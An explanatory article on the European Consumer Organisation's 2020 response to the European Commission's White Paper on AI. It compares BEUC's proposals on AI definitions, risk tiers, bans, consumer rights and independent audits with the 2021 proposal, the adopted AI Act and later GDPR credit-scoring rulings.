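# BEUC's 2020 response to the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

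## The White Paper and BEUC's reply

In February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, opened a consultation on how the European Union should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). It published a White Paper suggesting new rules mainly for "high-risk" uses. The European Consumer Organisation, a Brussels federation known by its French initials, BEUC, replied in June. BEUC's response (2020) asked for more: some duties for every algorithmic system, a set of enforceable consumer rights, and an overhaul of the law on compensation for defective products. The Commission proposed an AI law in April 2021, and the EU adopted it, with many changes, as the AI Act in 2024.

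BEUC was founded in 1962. Its members are more than 40 independent national consumer organisations from over 30 European countries, according to BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU pays part of BEUC's costs through an operating grant, so the Commission helps fund a group that lobbies it. This is common for public-interest groups in Brussels, and BEUC states that its views are its own. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts whom the Commission began to assemble in 2018 to advise it. BEUC recommended the group's definition of AI in 2020 and disclosed its membership in a footnote.

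### What the Commission put forward

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. A White Paper is a non-binding document in which the Commission sets out policy options and asks for reactions before it drafts a law. In this one, the Commission aimed to speed up the use of AI and address the risks of certain uses.

The White Paper called its plans for the first aim an "ecosystem of excellence". They included research and testing centres, training, finance for small firms, and faster adoption of AI in hospitals and public offices. The Commission estimated European investment in AI at about €3.2 billion in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America, and hoped to attract more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

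The White Paper proposed to create an "ecosystem of trust" through regulation. In April 2019 the expert group had published non-binding ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. Over 350 organisations then tested the group's checklist. The Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law already reflected some of the requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission also worried that separate national initiatives could fragment the single market. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for a five-level system of regulation, Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and Malta had introduced voluntary certification.

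The Commission concluded that a new law specifically on AI "may be needed". Its mandatory requirements would in principle apply only to high-risk applications. The Commission published a separate report on safety and liability with the White Paper.

### From the 2019 paper to the June response

BEUC had been asking for binding rules since before the White Paper. *AI Rights for Consumers*, dated 23 October 2019, argued that ethical guidance was not enough and listed seven rights that legislators should turn into enforceable law. It also argued that the greater the potential harm from a system, the stricter the rules should be, a principle that BEUC maintained in its later writing.

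On 19 December Pachl and BEUC's director general, Monique Goyens, wrote to the three commissioners responsible, Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton and Didier Reynders. Their letter, BEUC's *The EU's approach to regulating artificial intelligence* (2019), repeated the seven rights and endorsed the German Data Ethics Commission's idea of risk categories. BEUC's German member, vzbv, had sat on that commission too. The letter also cited a vzbv survey in which 75% of consumers regarded automated decisions as a risk if the underlying data and principles were unclear. Because of that condition, the figure is weak evidence of how people feel about automated decisions in general.

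Goyens and Pachl reminded the commissioners that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. In February the Commission launched a consultation instead. In a press release the same day, BEUC's *Europe's digital future must benefit consumers* (2020), Goyens called for "binding and enforceable rules" and warned that consumers would not take up the new products without safeguards. The Commission had made much the same argument, that lack of trust was holding AI back. The press release did not criticise the high-risk approach. BEUC did so in its full response of 12 June, where it agreed that new legislation was necessary and should be based on risk, but objected that the Commission planned to cover too little.

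The consultation closed two days later, on 14 June. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) lists 1,215 contributions: 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business organisations, 160 from civil society, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. The civil society group included 129 non-governmental organisations, 22 trade unions and 9 consumer organisations. Business contributors outnumbered consumer organisations by 39 to one. These counts are a poor measure of influence, however, because BEUC wrote for dozens of national organisations and many of the business replies came from associations with members of their own.

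A large majority of respondents saw gaps in the law or a need for new legislation, and most favoured a risk-based approach. BEUC agreed with the majority on both points.

Its response contained ten recommendations:

1. Refine the definition of AI in line with the expert group's, and use more specific terms where they fit better.
2. Cover all algorithmic systems, with duties that grow with the risk.
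3. Take a precautionary approach, with testing before deployment and bans as a last resort.
4. Give consumers control of their data when AI products and services use it.
5. Write a set of AI rights for consumers into law.
6. Address the effects of large-scale commercial surveillance on consumers' choices.
7. Account for AI's environmental footprint and encourage greener infrastructure.
8. Build a coherent system of checks, enforcement and remedies.
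9. Revise the Product Liability Directive.
10. Update consumer protection and safety law, especially the General Product Safety Directive.

### What counts as AI

The definition comes first because a system that falls outside it escapes every duty that a law attaches to AI. In the White Paper's introduction, the Commission wrote that AI was, "simply put", "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power". BEUC replied that this could apply to almost any software ever written. It is hard to disagree, since a payroll program combines all three. BEUC also said the definition left out how AI behaves, what it is for, and the setting in which people create it.

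BEUC then warned that companies would avoid the rules by arguing that their products were not AI. This does not quite follow, because a definition that fits all software leaves little room for that argument. The warning makes more sense if courts would be reluctant to apply such a loose definition literally, since companies could then dispute which products counted as AI.

A bigger problem with the objection is that the Commission had not offered the phrase as a legal definition. In its section on the scope of a future law, the Commission wrote that any legal definition must be flexible enough for technical progress and precise enough for legal certainty. It cited its own 2018 definition and the expert group's refinement of it, quoting both in footnotes. BEUC did not address these passages when it argued about the definition. Its objection was still partly right, because the same section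 then names only "data" and "algorithms" as the main elements of AI, and the Commission did not commit itself to either of the definitions it quoted.

The expert group defined an AI system much more fully, as software (possibly with hardware) that humans design to pursue a complex goal. The system takes in data about its environment, interprets them, reasons or otherwise processes the information, and decides on the best action. It may follow symbolic rules or learn a numerical model, and it can adapt by analysing the effects of its earlier actions. BEUC summarised this definition as seven features that a system "should have", including adaptation, which made an optional feature a requirement. An expert system that applies fixed rules written by specialists could therefore meet the group's definition but not BEUC's summary of it.

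BEUC preferred the term algorithmic decision-making (ADM), which refers to using an algorithm's output to make or prepare a decision that affects people or legal entities. The term covers the whole process, from collecting data to the resulting decision or recommendation, whether or not the system learns.

ADM is a broad term as well. BEUC's 2019 paper asked for it to be read broadly, giving the example of credit ranking, which would count even where the bank makes the final decision. The paper called AI the narrower concept. A landlord who ranks applicants with a points formula in a spreadsheet is using ADM, so BEUC cannot have objected to breadth as such. The advantage of its term is that it selects systems by their consequences, so it covers the landlord's spreadsheet but not a photo editor, which nobody uses to decide anything about a person.

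The term "automated decision-making" (ADM) is an awkward fit for software that writes text or steers a robot arm. BEUC therefore also recommended the terms "robotics" and "algorithmic systems", and asked that the new rules apply to all of them. But "algorithmic systems" is about as broad as the phrase BEUC had just criticised.

Other respondents, by contrast, "mostly requested a narrow, clear and precise definition", according to the European Commission, which did not say which groups did so. The definition in its 2021 proposal was reasonably clear but broad. Under Article 3(1), software was an AI system if it was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and could, for objectives set by humans, generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. The Commission could update the list by itself as technology changed.

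The list, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The third entry widened the definition most, because much ordinary software relies on statistics or search. The formulas banks have used for decades to score borrowers would have qualified.

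In *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021), its position paper on the proposal, BEUC saw a resemblance between this definition and the expert group's. The resemblance is loose, since the proposal's definition no longer mentioned a complex goal, the perception of an environment or the choice of a best action. BEUC also had a new worry about breadth. The proposal would have barred member states from restricting AI systems any further unless the regulation explicitly allowed it. Since the proposal placed duties on only a few systems, a wide definition could be worse for consumers than a narrow one, because it would have kept national parliaments from regulating a large amount of software on which the EU itself imposed almost nothing.

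During the negotiations, member states pushed to narrow the text. Civil society groups protested in AlgorithmWatch's *Protect people's rights, don't narrow down the scope of the AI Act!* that this would exclude many systems that already had stark consequences for people's rights and life prospects. After the political agreement of December 2023, financial trade bodies complained in EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) that the agreed definition might be broad enough to disrupt credit scoring, most of which uses simple statistical techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees.

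The final law has no list of techniques. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* had the same wording in August 2026. The definition closely follows that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so it is hard to credit BEUC or any other single respondent with it. Recital 12, part of the law's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by humans, which would include the landlord's spreadsheet if the landlord chose the points.

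People still dispute what "infers" means for simple statistics. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude several kinds of software from the definition, including sales dashboards, classical chess programs and forecasts that just repeat an average. They also exclude systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission concedes that these systems can infer but says they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this.

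It is unclear whether the passage exempts every regression model or only those that speed up some other calculation. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had objected to the version published that February and maintained that logistic regression is within the definition. The objection looks sound, because a logistic regression learns its weights from data. The Commission's example of supervised learning is a spam filter trained on labelled e-mails, and logistic regression is a standard way to build one.

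For consumers, this decides whether some credit scores count as AI. A regression-based score is automated decision-making (ADM), the term BEUC uses, however broadly or narrowly that term is read. In 2026 the digital rights group CDT Europe was still arguing against proposals to leave regression models out of the high-risk rules, because such models can affect people's rights in lending, insurance pricing and welfare decisions, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

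The European Commission says in its guidelines that the "vast majority" of systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the Act, because its duties for AI systems depend on their risk or on whether they fall within a short list of transparency cases.

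## Which AI systems the rules should cover

The Commission already planned in 2020 to leave most AI free of new duties and to place many duties on a small class of systems. BEUC wanted that class to be larger and also wanted some rules for the systems outside it.

### The two-part test

In the White Paper, the European Commission proposed two conditions, and an AI application would generally count as high-risk only if it met both:

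1. It operates in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission would review the list from time to time. Its examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and social security.
2. The particular use is likely to create significant risks. A hospital's appointment scheduler would normally fail this condition, because a fault in it would not do enough harm to justify a new law. The Commission suggested looking at the effects on people: legal or similarly significant effects, injury, death, serious damage, or effects that they cannot reasonably avoid.

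Some uses would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission named recruitment, other uses that affect workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance in public by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. It said it might also consider applications "affecting consumer rights", but gave no examples.

Under the White Paper, high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. Other AI systems would be subject only to existing law, such as data protection and consumer law. The Commission wanted to avoid a disproportionate burden, especially on small firms, and to provide legal certainty. A company outside the fixed list of sectors would usually know at once that it was exempt from the new requirements.

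### BEUC's objections

BEUC called the White Paper's definition of high risk tautological because it explains high risk by referring to significant risks. That criticism is fair for the sector condition, but the second condition also lists the effects that matter, and BEUC had itself quoted that list. BEUC recommended following the German Data Ethics Commission, whose phrase "regular or significant potential for harm" is no more precise than the White Paper's definition.

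BEUC's objection to selecting AI systems by sector is stronger. It asked why the law should treat two decisions differently if they rest on the same parameters and techniques, and the same biased algorithm causes the harm. Someone can lose a loan or a welfare benefit because of a biased score, but of these two areas, the Commission's examples included only social security.

BEUC wrote that smart cars, home assistants, delivery drones, social media feeds, streaming and financial services would all fall outside the rules. But the European Commission's list of high-risk sectors included transport, and the Commission used driverless cars to illustrate human oversight of high-risk systems. In the same passage, it used the rejection of a credit card application as an example, although finance was not on the list. The list was only illustrative, so the Commission could have added finance later,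 but the example suggests that sectors were a poor guide to the uses it was worried about.

BEUC also objected to having only two risk classes. Risk comes in degrees, so a system just below the threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, yet it would escape all the new duties. The Commission later conceded that risk runs continuously from zero to extremely high. Any legal threshold has this problem. A scale with more levels has more thresholds, but the duties change less at each one.

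### Duties that rise with potential harm

BEUC wanted a scale of duties instead of two classes. Basic duties, for example on transparency, would apply to every algorithmic system. The duties would become stricter as the potential harm increased, up to a ban where the harm to a person or to society would be irreversible.

BEUC cited the German Data Ethics Commission as its model. According to the European Commission, the lowest of the German system's five levels was no regulation, so BEUC was proposing stricter rules than its model for low-risk systems such as spam filters.

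An impact assessment before deployment would determine a system's place on the scale. BEUC wanted the assessment to start at the design stage and cover the system's whole life. It would consider factors such as the data, the type of model, the testing methods, the sector, the environmental harm and the business model. Authorities would set the method, and the result would have to be open to verification and challenge.

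This approach could cover harmful uses that nobody had thought to list. But it requires a judgement about each system instead of a list that companies can check, so it gives up much of the legal certainty the Commission wanted. If companies made the first assessment themselves, they would also have an incentive to find that the risk was low.

BEUC combined the scale with a precautionary principle that nobody should deploy a technology that poses significant harm until it has passed testing and certification. BEUC noted that the White Paper uses the word "ban" only in connection with the German proposal, and concluded that the Commission seemed willing to allow systems "regardless of their riskiness".

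The European Commission planned to check high-risk systems before they reached the market, and providers would have had to fix any shortcomings. But the plan had no way to deal with a system that meets every technical requirement and still serves an unacceptable purpose, because only a ban can do that.

### Emotion recognition and biometrics

BEUC's main example of a technology to keep off the market was software that claims to read emotions from facial expressions. BEUC worried that companies would use it to change, in real time, what consumers see or are offered. It cited *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review in which Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that the science of emotion could not support such products. BEUC wanted to keep the software off the market until companies had shown that it was harmless and met the requirements for reducing risk.

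The review is good evidence that the software misreads people. It does not support BEUC's other concern, manipulation, which would be a greater risk if the software worked.

The European Commission distinguished remote biometric identification from biometric authentication, which checks that someone is who they claim to be. It promised a "broad European debate" about what, if anything, could justify remote identification in public places.

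BEUC wanted that debate to cover other uses of biometric data too. It asked for an impact assessment and consultation with the regulator before any deployment. It said consumers should generally be able to choose another way to unlock a phone, log in to their online bank account or enter a concert. BEUC also wanted to limit or prohibit some uses, such as monitoring children in schools.

BEUC's response did not ask for a complete ban on facial recognition in public. In the consultation, 28% of respondents supported a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, and another 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it there.

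### The cost of covering everything

In the consultation, the Commission also asked whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications, as it had proposed. Of the respondents, 42.5% agreed and 30.6% had doubts.

Critics of broader rules feared duplication, conflicting obligations and overregulation, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the draft AI Act. Respondents also favoured judging risks sector by sector and case by case, nearly the opposite of BEUC's view. More than three quarters of companies did not explicitly mention the cost of complying with new rules.

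The Commission then compared several options in an impact assessment: a voluntary label, separate laws for particular problems, requirements for high-risk AI only, the same requirements plus voluntary codes for other systems (Option 3+), and requirements for all AI regardless of risk (Option 4). It chose Option 3+.

The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 by 2025 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using such a system might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

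Option 4 would have spread the suppliers' costs across all AI. The Commission's estimates of the totals for 2025 were:

| | Compliance | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI only | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| All AI (Option 4) | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The difference depends heavily on the Commission's assumption, made before legislators had settled the list, that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The Commission accepted that Option 4 would do the most to keep AI safe and protect fundamental rights. But it considered the cost disproportionate, because many systems pose little risk, and feared the burden would prevent useful low-risk products from being developed.

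This is a good argument against Option 4, which would have imposed the full high-risk requirements on every system. But BEUC had proposed a scale of duties, with only basic ones at the bottom, and none of the options was such a scale.

The Commission's figures give a rough idea of what BEUC's lowest level would have cost. Providing information made up about a third of the maximum compliance cost per system, so an equally demanding transparency duty for all AI might have cost around €1 billion. A short notice to consumers would have cost much less. The Commission considered but rejected a transparency duty for profiling and for automated decisions that affect people.

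### What the 2021 proposal changed

The proposal dropped the two-part test. Under Article 6, AI was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, that already needed an independent check under certain EU safety laws. It was also high-risk, without a separate test of the sector, if its use appeared in Annex III, a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and border control.

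The areas still limited which uses the rules could cover, much as sectors had in the White Paper. Under Article 7, the European Commission could add uses to Annex III only within those eight areas, and only if they were at least as risky as the uses already listed. In assessing the risk, it had to consider whether people could opt out, how vulnerable they were and how easily they could reverse the outcome. These criteria were much more specific than the 2020 test of "significant risks".

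The proposal also contained bans. Article 5 prohibited:

- subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour;
- systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort behaviour;
- certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities;
- live remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, except to search for victims, prevent imminent threats or find suspects in serious crimes.

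The first two bans applied only if physical or psychological harm was likely. Article 5 would not have banned a system that exploited an elderly person's confusion to sell them worthless subscriptions if the only harm was financial. The European Commission argued that existing data protection, consumer and digital services law could cover other manipulation of adults.

Emotion recognition stayed legal, and Article 52 only required its users to inform the people exposed to it. The article also required chatbots to be recognisable as AI and users of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to disclose them, with some exceptions. These duties applied whether or not a system was high-risk, but they covered only particular kinds of system, and most AI would have had no new duties under the proposal.

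In the White Paper, the European Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for AI outside the high-risk class, an idea that BEUC opposed and that was later dropped. Companies could choose whether to join, but the requirements would bind those that did. BEUC replied that a label is only as good as the rules and enforcement behind it. It added that labelling is harder for learning systems, which constantly change, than for food or fair-trade goods.

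In the consultation, 50.5% of respondents found the proposed label useful and 34% disagreed. The Commission abandoned it because of the cost to small firms, possible confusion with the CE mark on high-risk systems, the difficulty of writing standards for so many products, and the mixed response. BEUC's reasons were mostly different. Article 69 instead encouraged voluntary codes of conduct, a weaker commitment than the label.

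The codes could also include environmental aims. BEUC had asked the Commission to take account of AI's carbon emissions and electronic waste, and to encourage greener data centres and devices. BEUC cited an estimate that digital technologies produced 4% of greenhouse gas emissions, while the Commission put the share from information and communications technology at more than 2%.

BEUC also cited a finding that training one model could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. That figure came from an unusually compute-intensive automated search for a model design, so it is a poor guide to emissions from ordinary training. The Commission had agreed in 2020 that AI's environmental impact needed attention throughout a system's life, but in 2021 it proposed no general environmental requirement for AI.

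In April 2021, BEUC criticised the proposal as weak on consumer protection and too focused on a narrow range of AI. In its October position paper, it again asked for basic principles that would apply to all AI. It also wanted to extend the bans to social scoring by private companies and to manipulation that causes economic harm.

### An example: pricing health insurance

Suppose an insurer uses machine learning to set the price of each applicant's health insurance. A high price could leave someone with a chronic illness unable to afford cover.

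Under the White Paper, an AI system that set health insurance prices would probably have been high-risk if health insurance counted as healthcare, because the price can have a serious effect that applicants cannot easily avoid. If health insurance counted as finance, and finance was not on the list of high-risk sectors, the system would not have been high-risk however much harm it did, unless the Commission made an exception for it as an application affecting consumer rights.

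BEUC's scheme would have imposed basic transparency duties straight away. The impact assessment would then have covered the use of health data and the consequences of a high price, and would probably have led to strict duties, including an independent check before launch. BEUC also wrote, in a passage about online shopping, that there should be "no price differentiation" through automated assessments. It made no exception, so taken literally this would forbid the insurer's system and much ordinary insurance pricing, which BEUC probably did not intend.

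The 2021 proposal left out the insurer's pricing system. Annex III included credit scoring but not insurance, and Article 52 did not apply because the system was not a chatbot, a deepfake or an emotion recognition system. The insurer could have followed a voluntary code. The Commission could have added insurance pricing to Annex III later if it counted as an essential private service and was risky enough.

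Parliament and the member states expanded the AI Act's high-risk list to include systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance (Annex III, point 5(c)). A similar system that prices car insurance is not on the list. The dispute over whether the rules should cover simple statistical models also matters for insurance, because insurers have long used regression to set prices.

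### The adopted bans and the start dates

The adopted Act has broader bans than the proposal. Its ban on manipulation covers "significant harm", which can include financial harm, and its ban on social scoring extends to private companies. It prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Shops and advertisers may still use it, although BEUC's concern had been its commercial use. The Act also bans the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. These bans took effect on 2 February 2025.

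Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties were to start later, on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone both dates as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The duties would start once standards and other support were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The proposal would delay the health insurer's high-risk duties by up to 16 months.

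## Consumer rights, independent checks and remedies

Most rules on high-risk AI bind companies, and public authorities enforce them. BEUC also wanted consumers to have rights they could use themselves, and it did not want companies alone to check their own systems.

### The seven rights

BEUC took the seven rights in its 2020 response from its paper of the previous year, where BEUC described them at more length.

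| Right | What BEUC wanted | What a consumer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, explanation and objection | Consumers learn that an algorithm is making or preparing a decision about them, and how it works | Ask for an explanation, object, and ask for a human |
| Accountability and control | Companies monitor and document their systems and open them to regulators | Little directly |
| Fairness | The data, the method, the purpose and the outcome are all fair | Little, without a definition of "fair" |
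| Non-discrimination | No illegal discrimination and no "unfair differentiation" | Challenge illegal discrimination |
| Safety and security | Products stay safe for their whole life, with updates | Little directly |
| Access to justice | Victims get redress, and authorities punish offenders | Complain, sue, or join a collective action |
| Reliability and robustness | Systems are accurate, use suitable data and resist attacks | Little directly |

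Of the rights BEUC proposed, transparency, non-discrimination and access to justice give an individual something definite to claim. The other four are in effect duties on companies. A borrower cannot see whether a bank's model is robust, so a right to robustness is of little use to her unless an authority checks it. By October 2021 BEUC had recast those four as general principles for companies, but still asked for individual rights to explanation, objection and redress.

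Non-discrimination is partly a right that consumers could claim and partly an aspiration. BEUC argued in 2019 that the law mainly protects people against discrimination by characteristics such as skin colour, while an algorithm can sort them by other categories with much the same effect. It also gave the example of a system that correctly classifies a person as poor and then automatically refuses them a service. In 2021 it asked for a ban on "unfair discrimination based on economic factors". That would be hard to apply to lending, because a bank that ignored its applicants' finances would lend to people who could not repay, and BEUC did not say where fair differentiation ends.

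### A right to object without the limits of Article 22

BEUC's most exact demand concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, but only if three conditions hold:

- the decision rests solely on automated processing;
- the processing uses personal data;
- the decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

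Even then, a company may automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

BEUC wanted consumers to be able to object to automated decisions even if the three conditions were not met, because it feared they would otherwise have no way to oppose many common ones.

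The word "solely" in Article 22 is the biggest obstacle for consumers. The article does not apply if an employee makes the final decision, even if the employee nearly always follows the computer. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature is not enough to avoid the rule. But a consumer rarely knows what the employee did. Rijo also links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

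The condition about personal data matters less, because a statistic about a neighbourhood usually becomes personal data once a company uses it to judge a particular applicant. Dropping the condition would mainly help with decisions about groups, such as a price that a shop shows every visitor from one region.

Dropping the third condition, that a decision must have a significant impact, would have broadened the right to object the most. Consumers could then have objected to a film recommendation and asked for a human to review it, which would be expensive for a large service and help almost nobody. In 2019 and 2021, BEUC kept this condition. Only the 2020 response asked to drop it as well.

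A right to object is also weaker than Article 22 in that it only helps people who know about it and use it. Germany's data protection authorities treat Article 22 as a ban in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), and a company must obey a ban even if nobody complains. However, BEUC did not propose to abolish Article 22, so consumers would have had both protections.

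### Who checks the system

BEUC wanted an independent body to check that high-risk systems complied before sale, with the power to request design changes. Public authorities would approve the riskiest systems themselves. BEUC also wanted checks after sale for what it called "continued conformity", because software updates and learning can change how a system behaves.

BEUC also wanted authorities to be able to inspect systems, verify companies' own tests, stop illegal practices, impose penalties and award damages. Consumers would be able to reach a human who could explain and correct a decision. Consumer organisations would test products, alert authorities to problems and bring collective actions.

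The 2021 proposal met many of the demands about authorities. It let them see a provider's documentation and, where necessary, its source code, and impose fines. Providers had to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. They also had to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes a learning system made by itself did not count if the provider had planned for and assessed them in advance.

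The European Commission expected supervision to require between 1 and 25 full-time staff in each member state, depending on what authorities already existed. BEUC doubted that so many different authorities would all have enough money and expertise. It proposed an EU body of technical experts to help them, and wanted the Commission to be able to step in if national authorities did nothing.

The proposal was much further from what BEUC wanted on independent checks. Under Article 43, providers would generally assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. In the eighth, biometric identification, a provider could still choose self-assessment if it had applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices would go through the independent checks that already existed for those products.

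The European Commission's reasons were that expertise in auditing AI was "only now being accumulated" and that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the other risks AI raised. The Commission could extend independent assessment to the other areas later, taking into account how well self-assessment worked and whether there were enough qualified bodies. More than half of the respondents who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured combining self-assessment of risk beforehand with enforcement afterwards.

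BEUC argued that self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a system complies also wants to sell it as soon as possible. It asked that all high-risk systems be assessed independently, and that companies send the results to the authorities before launch and publish them. As evidence, it cited a survey in which products that passed independent checks were much safer and more likely to comply with the rules. The survey came from the International Federation of Inspection Agencies, whose members sell such checks, so it is weak support for requiring them.

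The conflict of interest is real, but BEUC did not explain where enough competent auditors would come from. Mandatory audits by people who do not understand the systems could delay products without making them safer. This is a good reason to introduce audits gradually, but not to do without them permanently. The 2024 Act kept self-assessment for the same seven areas.

BEUC's own scheme allowed the same conflict of interest, because a provider could have avoided the independent check by rating its system as medium risk in the preliminary self-assessment BEUC proposed in 2021.

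Under the proposal, a system would be presumed to meet the legal requirements if it followed harmonised standards, which private organisations write. BEUC accepted such standards for technical details but not for questions such as which kinds of bias are illegal. It quoted the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argued in *Standardizing AI* that setting standards for AI involves ethical and legal decisions that need political debate and that legislators cannot outsource to private bodies. Independent assessment would still leave these decisions to private bodies, because the auditor would apply the same standards.

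### The missing consumer

Article 3(4) of the 2021 proposal defined a "user" as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". Someone talking to a voice assistant at home was therefore not a user. When a bank used an AI system to score a customer, the user was the bank, not the customer. The duty to make high-risk systems transparent to users meant that a software company had to inform the bank, but the bank did not have to pass anything on to its customer.

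BEUC asked for a separate definition of "consumer", which would have had little effect by itself. The proposal also gave affected people no right to receive an explanation, complain to an authority or claim compensation.

The European Commission answered that transparency and traceability, together with strong checks after sale, would make effective redress possible. The new rules would complement existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and discrimination. Traceability would help, because a court can hardly reconstruct an automated decision if nobody kept records. But a consumer first has to know that a company used AI and then has to obtain the records, which the proposal made available to authorities but not to consumers.

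BEUC's counter-proposals of October 2021 were:

- an explanation for anyone whom an AI decision affects, and a right to object and ask for a human if the impact could be significant;
- a right to complain to an authority or go to court, with compensation for financial and other harm;
- a duty on companies to set up a complaints system and answer quickly;
- a right for consumer organisations to act for individuals, or in the general interest without anyone's mandate;
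- collective redress under the Representative Actions Directive, a 2020 law that lets qualified bodies sue on behalf of many consumers.

BEUC considered collective action the only realistic route to court for most consumers, because companies hold nearly all the information and few people would bear the cost of suing a large company over a small loss. To allow such actions under the AI Act, legislators only had to add it to the list of laws covered by the directive on collective action, as the Commission had already proposed for the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

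### What the adopted Act added

Parliament and the member states added an explanation, a complaint and collective redress, each in a separate article.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the person to a decision on it.

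Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), which reproduces the official text, the system must be high-risk under Annex III, in an area other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not cover AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, unless Annex III also lists its use.

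Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the Representative Actions Directive, so the Act's full title lists the directive among the amended laws. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) reproduces that title.

The AI Act replaced the word "user" with "deployer", which still excludes private use. This exclusion matters less than it did in 2021, because Articles 85 and 86 give rights to people who are not deployers. The Act still has no general right to object, and no right to human reconsideration or compensation.

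BEUC later wrote that it had "successfully called for" the right to explanation. It did ask for one, but the European Parliament also included such a right in its 2023 negotiating position, and the GDPR already contained something similar. It is therefore hard to tell how much influence BEUC had.

### An example: a refused loan

Suppose a consumer applies online for a car loan. A credit agency uses machine learning to turn her payment history into a score, and the bank refuses the loan.

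Article 22 of the GDPR applies if a computer alone decided on the refusal. The case is harder if a bank employee signs off on it, because the bank can say that a human decided and the agency can say that it only calculated a number.

The EU Court of Justice closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the lender gives real weight to other information, such as the applicant's income and savings, the score may still fall outside Article 22.

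On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the Court required a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data the agency had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

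The legal scholar Ruth Janal wrote in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026) that these rulings were among three from 2023 and 2025 that limited credit agencies and strengthened people's access to information. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's blanket trade secret defence and ruled that the agency must explain how it weighs each type of data. Rijo (2026) reported in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges sent four cases back to a court in Dresden and found that six appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers.

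Germany has also created a new exception for scoring, in force since 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz stresses that the exception only lifts the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a credit agency still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR to process the data.

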